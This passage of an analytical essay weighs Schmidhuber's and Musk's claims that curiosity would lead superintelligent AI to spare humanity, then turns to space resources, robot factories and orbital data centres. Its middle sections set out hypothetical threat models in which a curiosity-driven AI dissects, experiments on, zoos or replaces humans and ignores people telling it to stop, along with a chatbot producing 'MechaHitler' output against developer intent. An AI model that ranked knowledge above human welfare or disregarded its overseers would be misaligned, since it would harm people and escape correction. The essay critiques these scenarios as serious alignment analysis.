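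Prediction also takes more computation when some causes are hidden. In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting bits from the network and had it predict the result. The computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if it had to try every combination. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 combinations, and forty have about a trillion. A person's actions tomorrow depend on a great many memories and intentions that an observer can't see.

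None of this is enough to make people interesting, because an agent rewarded for compression progress also gets bored with things it can't learn to predict. An observer of a chaotic system such as the weather can learn how often each kind of day occurs and treat the rest as noise. An AI might similarly know what share of people will leave their jobs next year and treat which ones leave as random. It would then be bored with people even though it couldn't predict what each of them would do. So Schmidhuber's conclusion only requires AIs to learn everything they can about humans with the resources they have, not to understand humans "completely".

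### How far interest would have to fade

Humans could also become dull by comparison. Schmidhuber writes that his curious agent gets bored with data when making them compressible takes more effort than making other data compressible. An AI might leave people for a subject that gives it more bits per hour of computing, even if it knew it could still discover a good deal about them.

This is the best argument that the AI's interest in people would fade, but that interest may not fall to zero. Suppose people offer half as much learnable structure as a rival subject for the same amount of data, and both follow the curve above with β at 0.3. The AI always reads about whichever subject is currently more rewarding. It starts with the rival, whose rewards fall as the AI learns, until the two subjects are equally rewarding. It then divides its reading between them, reading about a tenth as much about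 people as about the rival. If people offer only a tenth as much structure, the AI reads about 1/2,000 as much about them. Even with that small share, a civilization of AIs spread across the solar system might do more research on humans than humans do now.

The result is different if the alternative's rewards never fall. The encryption machine gives the same reward for every new key, so once the AI got less reward from people than from the machine, it would have no reason to return to them. Whether the AI's interest in people shrinks or ends therefore depends on what else is available.

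### Predicting the next discovery

An AI that studies people has no general way to tell when it understands them completely and can stop. No method can find the shortest program for every set of data, so a shorter description of humankind might always exist. The AI has to guess whether it would find one with more work. In their May 2026 paper on this problem, Herrmann and Schmidhuber found that recent progress was the best sign of future progress.

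They define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from more effort. When an agent with a compressed history, B, comes across a new object, o, it estimates how much shorter their combined description is likely to get. If o is random, no progress can be expected. If o has patterns of its own, the agent can save bits on o. The most interesting case is when o and B help to explain each other, so that o also shortens the description of things the agent has long known. People could easily be this interesting to a young AI that had learned from human books, because watching them would explain much of what it had read.

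As the agent works on the combination, the length of its best description stays level and then suddenly drops. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call the time since the last drop the stagnation length, and measure it in bits of model complexity. If the last drop came with a model of m bits and the agent has since tried models of up to t bits, the chance of any further drop is roughly 2^−(t−m), apart from a correction factor that depends on the length of the data. Without that factor, the chance is about one in 1,000 after 10 bits without progress and one in a million after 20.

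The expected size of the next drop depends on the agent's prior, its assumption about what kinds of data the world tends to contain. The table shows an agent that has a description of 1,000 bits and has tried models of up to 200 bits.

| Prior | Assumption about the data | Likely saving if another drop comes |
|---|---|---|
| Length prior | A monkey typed them at random, so only their length matters | 2 bits |
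| Algorithmic prior | A monkey typed the program that produced them, so data with short programs are common | 400 bits |
| Speed prior | As above, but programs that run for a long time are also unlikely | The agent expects no further drop |

Under the algorithmic prior, another drop is also about 800 times as likely as under the length prior (the rough formula includes this difference in its correction factor), so the expected progress is about 160,000 times as large. Under the speed prior, the agent assumes that it would already have found any better description. Two AIs with the same knowledge of humans could therefore make opposite decisions about whether to keep studying them.

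The proofs involve running times far too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested their results on three very simple kinds of computer. They ran all the programs up to a certain length, about 120 million on one system, 34 million on another and 2.3 billion on the third. For outputs that several programs could produce, they checked how much shorter the programs became with more running time. The longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The main difference from the theory was that some progress remained under the speed prior too.

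In the theory, how recently the last discovery came matters far more than how many there have been or how large they were. An AI that had learned from people for a thousand years would give up on them after a fairly short period without progress. It could be wrong to do so and might not yet have understood them, because some data yield a breakthrough only after a very long wait, though such data are rare under all three priors.

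However, Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that these priors describe the natural world well, because they do not expect a long, steady series of discoveries to stop suddenly. They describe biological systems, weather and climate as "an almost endless well of regularities" in which each discovery leads to new puzzles. For such things, a long history of progress would be a better sign of future progress than the date of the last discovery. They have not yet found a prior with this property, so this remains a conjecture. Schmidhuber told Fridman that AIs would understand life and lose interest, but his later paper with Herrmann suggests that life may never run out of things to discover. If that is right, an AI that had made steady progress on life for centuries would have good reason to keep studying it.

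The theory also deals with one fixed object at a time. Each new generation of people would be a new object, and an AI would have to judge from earlier generations whether the new one was worth examining.

### Whether other AIs would be more interesting

In the fourth step of his argument, Schmidhuber claims that AIs will turn their attention to other AIs. In the BCG interview, he compared them with frogs and politicians. But frogs pay attention to other frogs because they need mates, and politicians watch each other because they compete for votes. These examples support his separate argument about shared goals. His argument about curiosity depends on whether an AI could save more bits by studying other AIs than by studying anything else.

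There are good reasons to think a curious AI could lose interest in humans. Computation can create things to learn even when the starting rules are simple. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, began with only the rules and a learning method, and ended with megabytes of knowledge about how to play. A civilization of AIs would do a vast amount of computing, and some of the results would be new to each of them.

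AIs could also adapt to keep surprising each other. In 1997 Schmidhuber built a system of two competing programs that proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results. The winner took the loser's stake, so each program gained by finding patterns the other hadn't yet learned. Once both knew a pattern, neither could win a bet with it. Such an opponent keeps producing new problems at about the right level of difficulty, which humans could hardly do for a superintelligence.

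Other AIs could also be teachers. If one had discovered a law that explained a million bits of another's history, it could send the law in a short message. The second AI would then be able to store its history in fewer bits without having to search for the law itself.

But a lot of computation doesn't guarantee a lot to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on three cellular automata with similar rules and equal computation. One produced patterns so simple that the model soon had nothing left to learn, and another produced what looked like noise. Only the third kept giving the model something to learn. Other AIs could be dull in either of the first two ways. An AI could describe a near-copy of itself in very few bits by listing the differences. A much smarter AI might be as unpredictable as noise, and so might the messages between other AIs, because a well-compressed message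 has no patterns left for an outsider to find. The most informative neighbours would be different enough to know something new but still similar enough to understand. Schmidhuber expects trillions of different types of AIs, so some may fit this description.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also see a limit to what a society of agents can do. In their view, social interaction only spreads the problem of finding interesting things over many agents, and one can treat the whole society as a single agent that learns from data it made itself. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) warned that such data may lack the depth of natural objects. A system that learns from them could progress at first and then gain less from each round. AIs in this position would need data from outside their society, which they could get from people, but also from other living things,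 the weather and the stars.

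## Whether being interesting would protect humans

Even if AIs eventually lose interest in people, they would first be fascinated by them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber described only the later lack of interest as protection. In an interview released by the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in January 2025, he argued that the earlier interest would protect people too. According to the episode summary, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he expects AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and therefore to want to protect life.

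The idea is plausible, because a scientist with only one specimen has good reason to take care of it. In the same interview, Schmidhuber discussed the possibility that Earth is the first place from which AIs will expand into space. If so, AIs would have no other example of how biology leads to AI.

Schmidhuber expects there to be "AI historians", but they could learn most of what they wanted to know from archives. A historian of ancient Rome works from inscriptions, letters and ruins, and doesn't need to meet anyone who lives in Rome today.

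Schmidhuber has also given an example of curiosity that harms what it studies. He told The Hindu that parents let their children play, be curious and explore, but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. A child may be very interested in ants and burn them out of curiosity, and the reason to stop comes from the parents.

### Musk's argument for a curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he went further than Schmidhuber's prediction about how curious AIs will behave and proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He wanted an AI that was as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and he expected it to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is far more interesting than Mars. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted and criticized these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment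 Plan* (2023).

Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with moral rules, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a moral goal could flip and pursue the opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens. He adds that if it did, a curious AI could also flip, and would then prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

Musk repeated this view in 2026 to his biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview recorded on 6 August and released on 20 October. In the edited Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that a curious AI would naturally see human civilization as a valuable example of evolution, and that a human society on several planets would give it much more to study than a barren universe. In another Chinese account, 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he says only that such an AI might prefer to see humanity continue.

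Schmidhuber does not expect people to stay in control of AIs that are far more intelligent than they are. He compares humans' future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people mostly leave alone inside its boundaries.

In a Tablet magazine interview released on 1 December, Musk suggested that humans may be only the program that starts up digital superintelligence. He hoped that it would then guard them, and proposed that its goal could be to give humanity as a whole the greatest possible freedom of action, according to 虎嗅网's translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This goal is different from curiosity, and it would be unnecessary if curiosity were enough to keep people free. Musk made all these remarks in interviews, so they are evidence of what he believes but not of how his company trains its models.

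### Interesting compared with what

A powerful AI would have many more options than the two Musk compares, a world with humans and a world without them. Its curiosity would protect people only if preserving them were more interesting than anything else it could do with the same land, matter and energy.

Suppose an AI expects to learn 1 unit a year from a barren planet, 100 from the Earth as it is, and 1,000 from an Earth it has rebuilt and filled with creatures it designed. This AI would agree with Musk that humanity is much more interesting than not, but it would still replace humanity because it expects to learn more from the rebuilt Earth.

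Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying happy humans, a curious AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. It might want to study suffering, or make half of humanity suffer and compare them with the rest. It might also be interested in the wrong things about people. If fingerprints turned out to be more complex than food culture, it could grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. The example is deliberately silly, but there is no reason to expect that what makes people hard to predict is also what makes their lives good.

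Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a similar argument in "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Eight billion people need farms, cities and a tolerable climate, while an AI pursuing discoveries could use the same land for computers and laboratories. How much it would gain depends on what it could get elsewhere, but curiosity alone gives it no reason to pass up even a small gain.

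Musk could reply that some knowledge requires free people. An AI that wants to know how a free civilization develops over the next thousand years has to leave one alone, because interfering would spoil the data. This is a real reason for restraint, and it fits his picture of a nature reserve. But it protects only as many people as the study needs, since researchers can compare one untouched group with any number of altered ones.

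### The wrong kind of curiosity

The argument also assumes that developers can give an AI the kind of curiosity they intend. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, but whose real goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because then there would be nothing left that it didn't know. An AI that was curious only about things that already existed might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated.

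Schmidhuber's formula avoids the first of these problems, because destroying things earns no compression progress by itself. But the encryption machine exploits a loophole in the formula, and Alexander predicted that most formal definitions of curiosity would have a similar one.

If Anyone Builds It points to xAI's chatbot, Grok, as evidence that developers can't give an AI exactly the desires they want it to have. The company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. One chatbot's reaction to an instruction is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want, but it does show that a company can ask for truth-seeking and get something very different.

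Alexander adds that people could tell an obedient AI to stop if it started dissecting them, but an AI that aims only to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to listen.

### Samples, recordings and simulations

An AI could stay interested in humanity without keeping most humans alive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that AIs might preserve humanity as a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026). Zoos can maintain a species with a few hundred animals.

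An AI could answer many questions about humans from a small sample. To estimate the share of people with some trait to within one percentage point, it would need a random sample of about 9,600 people, whether the population was ten million or eight billion. But languages, markets and religions need large populations, and a larger population also includes more unusual people.

The learning curve that Finzi and colleagues found gives a rough idea of what the AI would lose. If the curve applied to people, with β at 0.3 and the same amount of data from each person, a tenth of humanity would contain only a fifth of the learnable structure. An AI that could keep everyone without using resources it wanted would therefore have a good reason to do so. Otherwise, it would compare what each additional person taught it with what else it could do with those resources.

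A few hard disks could hold a recording of everything a person senses in a lifetime. But a recording shows only what people did, and a scientist also wants to know what they would have done in other circumstances.

Alexander thinks a curious AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then simulate the rest. The simulations might not need to be accurate. The computer game SimCity represents each citizen as little more than a set of traffic preferences, which is enough to study traffic. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he expects the AI wouldn't care.

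A curious AI might study living people rather than simulate them, because an accurate simulation could take an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that a human brain produces about 30 watts. If a faithful simulation needed much more power than a living person, the AI would save energy by studying the person. That would give it a reason to keep people alive, though not necessarily to let them live as they like.

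### Experiments and laboratory animals

Some of the most informative experiments harm their subjects. Doctors learned what many parts of the brain do by studying patients who had injured those parts. Watching healthy people would have taught them much less, because a healthy brain doesn't show which part does what. An AI could learn faster by causing the injuries itself, and it would have no reason not to if curiosity were its only motive.

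The closest real example is how scientists treat laboratory animals. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that the flies rarely fare well as a result. He also mentions researchers who made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Laboratory rats have food, shelter and many descendants because scientists are interested in them, but they don't live long or freely.

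The comparison with rats has limits. Scientists often study rats as a substitute for people, whereas biologists who study whales or apes in the wild often campaign to protect them. Human civilization is also much harder to replace than a rat, so an AI might take much better care of civilization as a whole than of any one person.

The comparison also looks too hopeful. Many laboratories have ethics committees and rules about pain because people care about animals as well as being curious about them. An AI motivated only by curiosity would have no such rules.

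Musk's example of the chimpanzee shows that being interesting does little to determine how a species is treated. Biologists have spent decades quietly watching chimpanzees in reserves, while laboratory researchers infected others with hepatitis. Both groups were interested in chimpanzees. The reserves exist because some people also wanted the animals to live well, and the species is still endangered.

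### Agents that seek only knowledge

Researchers have described mathematically how an agent would behave if its only motive were to learn. Orseau introduced the first such agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). It gets no reward from a teacher and tries only to find out what kind of world it is in. Leike and Hutter distinguish two types in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). One looks for observations that it considered unlikely, so noise distracts it, while the other looks for observations that change its beliefs about how the world works.

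Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, studied the second type. It starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. The information it gains from an observation is

IG = Σ w_new(ν) · log₂ [w_new(ν) / w_old(ν)]

where ν is a possible world, w_old(ν) and w_new(ν) are its probabilities before and after the observation, and the sum covers all the worlds on the list.

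Suppose the agent thinks a dose of a drug is equally likely to be harmless to all humans or fatal to all of them. If it gives the dose to one person, the probability of the true hypothesis rises from ½ to 1, and the agent gains log₂ 2, or one bit. If it flips a fair coin instead, it gains nothing, because neither result changes its beliefs about how the world works. The experiment on the person is therefore worth more, and the formula has no penalty for the person's death.

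Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, doesn't mistake noise for information, and avoids actions that lead to traps it can't escape.

The first result means that the agent can learn what a deadly virus would do without releasing it. That sounds reassuring, but the result leaves open which experiments the agent will carry out before it learns this. The third result protects the agent's own ability to keep learning, so the death of all humans would not be a trap in this sense if the agent could go on to study other things.

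Musk's argument has a sound basis, because the agent would still count the loss of everything it could have learned from people, and so would have a reason not to destroy them too early. However, it would lose very little information if one person among eight billion died. The total it could learn is also limited if its starting beliefs have finite entropy, meaning that it would take a finite number of bits on average to tell it which world it is in. In that case, it can't expect to gain more than that number of bits in its whole existence. Once it knew that the encryption machine chose its keys at random, new keys would be noise to it.

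Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against other goals. That makes them efficient learners, but it also leaves them without any other goal that could restrain them.

### Agents that try everything

Another result, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), concerns agents that explore to find rewards and are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. This means that in any world a computer could simulate, including worlds with random events, such an agent eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is in. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets this standard if it does as well as possible from there.

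The guarantee forces the agent to try everything again and again. Suppose it has pressed a red button ten times without any benefit and decides never to press it again. In one possible world, exactly like ours so far, the eleventh press brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent would fail in that world, so it wouldn't have the guarantee. The same applies after a million presses.

Suppose that some of the things the agent tries have at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it on each attempt. Its chance of surviving n such attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Since the agent never stops trying them, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

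The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities with any fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

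The event could also be the death of every human, but the theorem doesn't prove that this will happen. The agent might destroy itself first, or people might get out of its reach. The theorem applies equally to the event that humans become permanently safe. Either event would rule out the other, and the theorem doesn't establish which will come first or how long it will take. It does show that this kind of thorough exploration includes no exception for irreversible harm to the agent or anyone else.

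The theorem also does not apply to every curious AI. AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable possibilities by their probability, is not guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always earns half a point. A risky action earns nothing until an unknown date and a full point from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the date will never come. Trying the risky action at the start raises the agent's expected average from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and fails, any further attempt would have an expected value of at most 0.46, so it sticks with the safe action.

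As a child, one of the paper's authors faced a similar choice when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he would never know. A superintelligence could be just as careful about risks to itself, but it would be that careful with people only if it also weighed harm to them against what it could learn.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer design, called Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Over time it does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less. If the mentor was a person who refused to experiment on others, Mentee's exploration would not harm them either. But that protection would come from the mentor's values. When Mentee isn't exploring, it maximizes its reward, so people would be safe only if the reward included their safety.

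Curiosity by itself gives an AI a reason to keep whatever it can still learn from, which might be all of humanity, a few thousand people or an archive. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will live well or be free, and any protection lasts only as long as the AI's interest. Laboratories often kill their animals at the end of a study, even when nobody wishes them harm, because keeping them costs money and the researchers have learned what they wanted to know.

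## Where the energy and matter of the solar system are

In the fifth step of his argument, Schmidhuber told the BBVA audience that outer space has almost all the matter and energy that AIs need to build more robots and more AIs. He is right about energy, and about matter if any kind will do, but the Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets. AIs also can't use the resources in space until somebody has built the machines to collect them.

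### How much sunlight misses the Earth

The Sun shines equally in all directions. When its light has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of this light with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius. Its share of the sunlight is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

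or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. For every unit of sunlight that reaches the Earth, 2.2 billion units miss it. Schmidhuber's usual figure of two billion is close, and when he says "a billion times" he understates his own case by half. Edge's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* also puts the Earth's share at about one part in two billion.

Almost all of this energy passes between the planets and leaves the solar system, although he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the rest of the solar system "gets" it, which makes it sound as if it falls on the other planets. All eight planets together catch about four billionths of the Sun's light, and Jupiter catches nearly half of that. To use the rest, AIs would have to put collectors in its way. A very large number of collectors orbiting a star to capture much of its light is known as a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

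| | Watts | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion times |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,700 times |
| Human energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |

The middle row shows how much room for growth remains on Earth. Edge calculated that solar cells supplying all the energy humans used, then 13 trillion watts, would cover less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the land. To supply today's 20 trillion watts, they would cover about a third of 1 per cent.

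An AI that wanted only a little more power would also gain much less than a factor of two billion by going to space. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Elon Musk said that a solar panel produces about five times as much energy in space as on the ground, because space has no night, seasons or weather, according to pv magazine's *Musk at WEF* (2026). That fivefold gain is the relevant figure for the first power station in orbit, whereas the factor of two billion is a limit on how far a civilization could eventually grow.

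How soon that limit matters depends on the rate of growth. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about 300 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If AIs doubled it every year, it would reach that level in 13 years and equal the whole output of the Sun in 44. Heat would be a problem sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes the rate at which the Earth can radiate waste heat into space as the hardest limit on a machine economy, one that eventually pushes industry off the planet. So Schmidhuber's premise gives fast-growing AIs a good reason to expand into space, but not necessarily to start there.

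### Where the rock and metal are

The figures for matter are less one-sided.

| | Mass (Earth = 1) | Main materials |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and Saturn | 413 | Hydrogen and helium |
| Uranus and Neptune | 32 | Water, ammonia and methane |
| Earth | 1 | Rock and iron |
| Venus | 0.82 | Rock and iron |
| Mars | 0.11 | Rock and iron |
| Mercury | 0.055 | Iron and rock |
| The Moon | 0.012 | Rock |
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | Rock, metal and some ice |

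The Earth has only about 0.2 per cent of the planets' total mass, but most of the rest is hydrogen and helium, and nobody knows how to make a robot factory mostly out of those. Jupiter also contains heavier elements, but they lie deep inside it, and lifting a kilogram away from Jupiter takes 28 times as much energy as lifting it away from the Earth. The Earth has 51 per cent of the mass of the four rocky planets.

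Schmidhuber usually puts the robot factories in the asteroid belt, which has about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. Even the Moon has 30 times as much mass as the belt. Sunlight in the belt is about a seventh as strong as at the Earth's distance from the Sun, so a solar-powered factory there would need seven times as many panels.

One point in Schmidhuber's favour is that most of the Earth is out of reach. The deepest hole ever drilled reaches about 12 kilometres, and most of the planet's iron is in the core, which begins 2,900 kilometres down. The top kilometre of all the land on Earth contains about a sixth as much material as the asteroid belt. Robots could take a small asteroid apart completely, because it has weak gravity and no hot interior.

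The belt also contains enough material to collect a great deal of sunlight. If robots turned all of it into solar collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre and placed them at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would catch a little under 1 per cent of the Sun's light, or about 19 million times as much as reaches the Earth. This would leave no material for computers. To catch all the light at that distance, the collectors would have to weigh about a fifth as much as kitchen foil of the same area. AIs would therefore run short of asteroids only if they wanted a large share of the Sun's output.

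At that point they might turn to planets. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes how Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for self-copying space probes with a procedure for taking planets apart. They concluded that humanity could, within decades, start a project to colonize the whole reachable universe. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 78 minutes, and early collectors could power the removal of material for later ones, so energy would not be the obstacle. But this is an argument about what physics allows, and nobody has built any of the machines.

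An AI that wanted only sunlight could ignore the Earth for a very long time. But wanting as much rock and metal as possible could also give an AI a reason to stay, because the Earth is the largest supply outside the giant planets, where such material is much harder to reach.

### The cost of leaving the Earth

The energy needed to lift one kilogram from the Earth's surface and out of its gravity is

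GM/R ≈ 62.6 million joules ≈ 17 kilowatt-hours

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and R is its radius. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is less than two dollars' worth of electricity. The same calculation gives about a 22nd of this energy for the Moon, and less than a 400th for Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Once AIs had factories in such places, they could move material around far more cheaply than from the Earth.

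Rockets cost much more than two dollars per kilogram because they have to lift their own fuel. The ratio between a rocket's mass at launch and its mass when the fuel has run out is

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

where Δv is the total change of speed it needs and v is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and a good methane engine has an exhaust speed of about 3.5. The ratio is then about 15. A rocket without separate stages would weigh 15 tonnes at launch for every tonne that reached orbit, and much of that last tonne would be the empty rocket. Companies now charge a few thousand dollars per kilogram, mostly to pay for the rocket and the people who prepare it rather than the fuel. That is why reusable rockets matter so much to plans for industry in space.

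The largest of these is Starship, made by Musk's company SpaceX. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reports that Starship has reached orbit twice and that regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year. SpaceX says its plans for computing in space need thousands.

### Building the first factories

A factory that copies itself would make launch costs much less important, since only the first one would have to come from Earth. Schmidhuber says no such factory exists. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear, he said that 3D printers can print some of their own parts, but none can make a complete copy of itself. That takes many other machines to mine and refine the raw materials, make the parts that can't be printed and assemble everything, as well as many people to manage the work and repair what breaks. He expects societies of machines to do all these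 jobs eventually, and strong commercial pressure to build them, because their owners would become very rich.

Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) sets out a plan for expanding industry in stages from the Moon to the asteroid belt. In an early stage, robots build circuit boards and simple components but import their computer chips. Later they build lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. They then make their own chips and build robots for the asteroid belt. In the last stage, a nearly autonomous industry makes everything it needs. Importing chips would be a minor inconvenience for most space industry, since chips are light and valuable. But a civilization of AIs would need chips more than anything else, and under this plan they are among the last things it could make for itself.

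Distance is another reason to start with the Moon. A radio signal from Earth reaches it in 1.3 seconds, so people can steer robots there with only a short delay. Signals to the middle of the asteroid belt take 14 to 31 minutes each way. Robots there would have to deal with a jammed drill or a broken arm on their own.

The plan compares the intelligence its robots need with that of lizards, then mice, and finally monkeys. AIs in 2026 far surpass monkeys at mathematics but are still poor at physical work. In 2024 Schmidhuber told the BBVA audience that no robot could come to your house and fix the wiring. According to Media Marketing, he said in May 2026 that AI had not yet conquered the physical world.

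Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely. In a preprint, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa used large language models to judge how hard it would be for AI systems to sustain themselves without people, on Earth and in space. The resulting estimate was that it could take more than a century with current technology, though human help could make it much faster. These language model judgments are weak evidence about factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gives a much more optimistic estimate that once AI can replace human labour, robot factories could double in number about once a year.

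Machines would have an advantage over people once this industry existed. Schmidhuber says that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitable robots, and Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) agrees that machines are far ahead of us in using its resources. It also quotes the planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, who would like to see the whole biosphere spread beyond Earth, starting with enclosed habitats. So it isn't certain that humans "won't be able to follow", at least within the solar system.

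### Trillions of factories by 2050

At WIRED2016, Schmidhuber said that by 2050 the asteroid belt would hold trillions of self-replicating robot factories, and that AI would colonize the galaxy a few million years later. Futurism reported the talk under the incorrect headline *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*.

The asteroid belt has enough material for a trillion factories, about 2.4 million tonnes each, but time is the problem. Going from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. If the first factory had started work at the end of 2026, the number would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by the end of 2050. If the first one starts in 2035, the number would have to double every four and a half months.

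At Forethought's rate of one doubling a year, a single factory at the end of 2026 would become about 17 million by the end of 2050. The target of a trillion is about 60,000 times as many, and would be reached in 2066, or around 2075 if the first factory opened in 2035.

The 2050 date therefore looks very unlikely, although AI engineers might find a faster way to build factories. The general prediction is more plausible, because exponential growth would make up for a late start within decades. According to TelecomTV, Schmidhuber was already less specific in June 2017, saying only that the expansion would start this century.

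Asteroid mining has hardly begun. Japan's Hayabusa2 mission brought back about 5 grams of material in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 122 grams in 2023. Both visited asteroids that come close to the Earth rather than ones in the main belt. The American company AstroForge launched a small spacecraft towards another near-Earth asteroid in February 2025, but soon lost contact with it.

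### Computers in orbit

Companies have made more progress with plans to put AI computers in space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for groups of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and communicate by laser. It planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram before such a system could compete with the energy costs of a data centre on the ground, and thought this might happen by the mid-2030s. According to Murphy, in *Forecast 2050*, the startup Starcloud raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, and its founder, Philip Johnston, sees data centres in space as a first step towards a civilization that uses energy on the scale of a planet or star.

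SpaceX has by far the largest plan. It asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and just afterwards, at the beginning of February 2026, it bought Musk's AI company, xAI (Via Satellite, 2026). In June Musk presented AI1, a satellite design 70 metres across with 150 kilowatts of computing power and a liquid-filled radiator. The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) has a misleading title, because SpaceX had only unveiled its plans. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong interest in making the plans sound achievable.

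A satellite needs a radiator because it has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it can lose heat only as infrared radiation. An ideal surface at 27°C gives off about 460 watts per square metre. To cool one AI1 satellite, a flat panel radiating from both sides would need an area of about 160 square metres, which is smaller than a tennis court. Heat is manageable for one satellite, but a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators.

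The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, in November 2026. SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If SpaceX waited until the first deadline to start launching, it would have to launch about 390 satellites a day for seven years. Musk had said in January and June that computing in space was two to three years away.

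Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, because launches and cooling are limited and the chips wear out and are hard to replace. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but the launch figures support him. If each Starship carries 100 tonnes and each tonne of satellite provides 100 kilowatts of computing power, the 145 launches a year would add about 1.5 gigawatts. To add 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need 10,000 launches, or more than one an hour.

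Companies are building almost all AI computing on the ground, where a single large data centre can draw about a gigawatt. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. Their average power use would therefore rise from 47 to 108 gigawatts, or by about 10 gigawatts a year. Even if all the approved Starship launches carried only AI satellites, they could provide only about a seventh of that growth.

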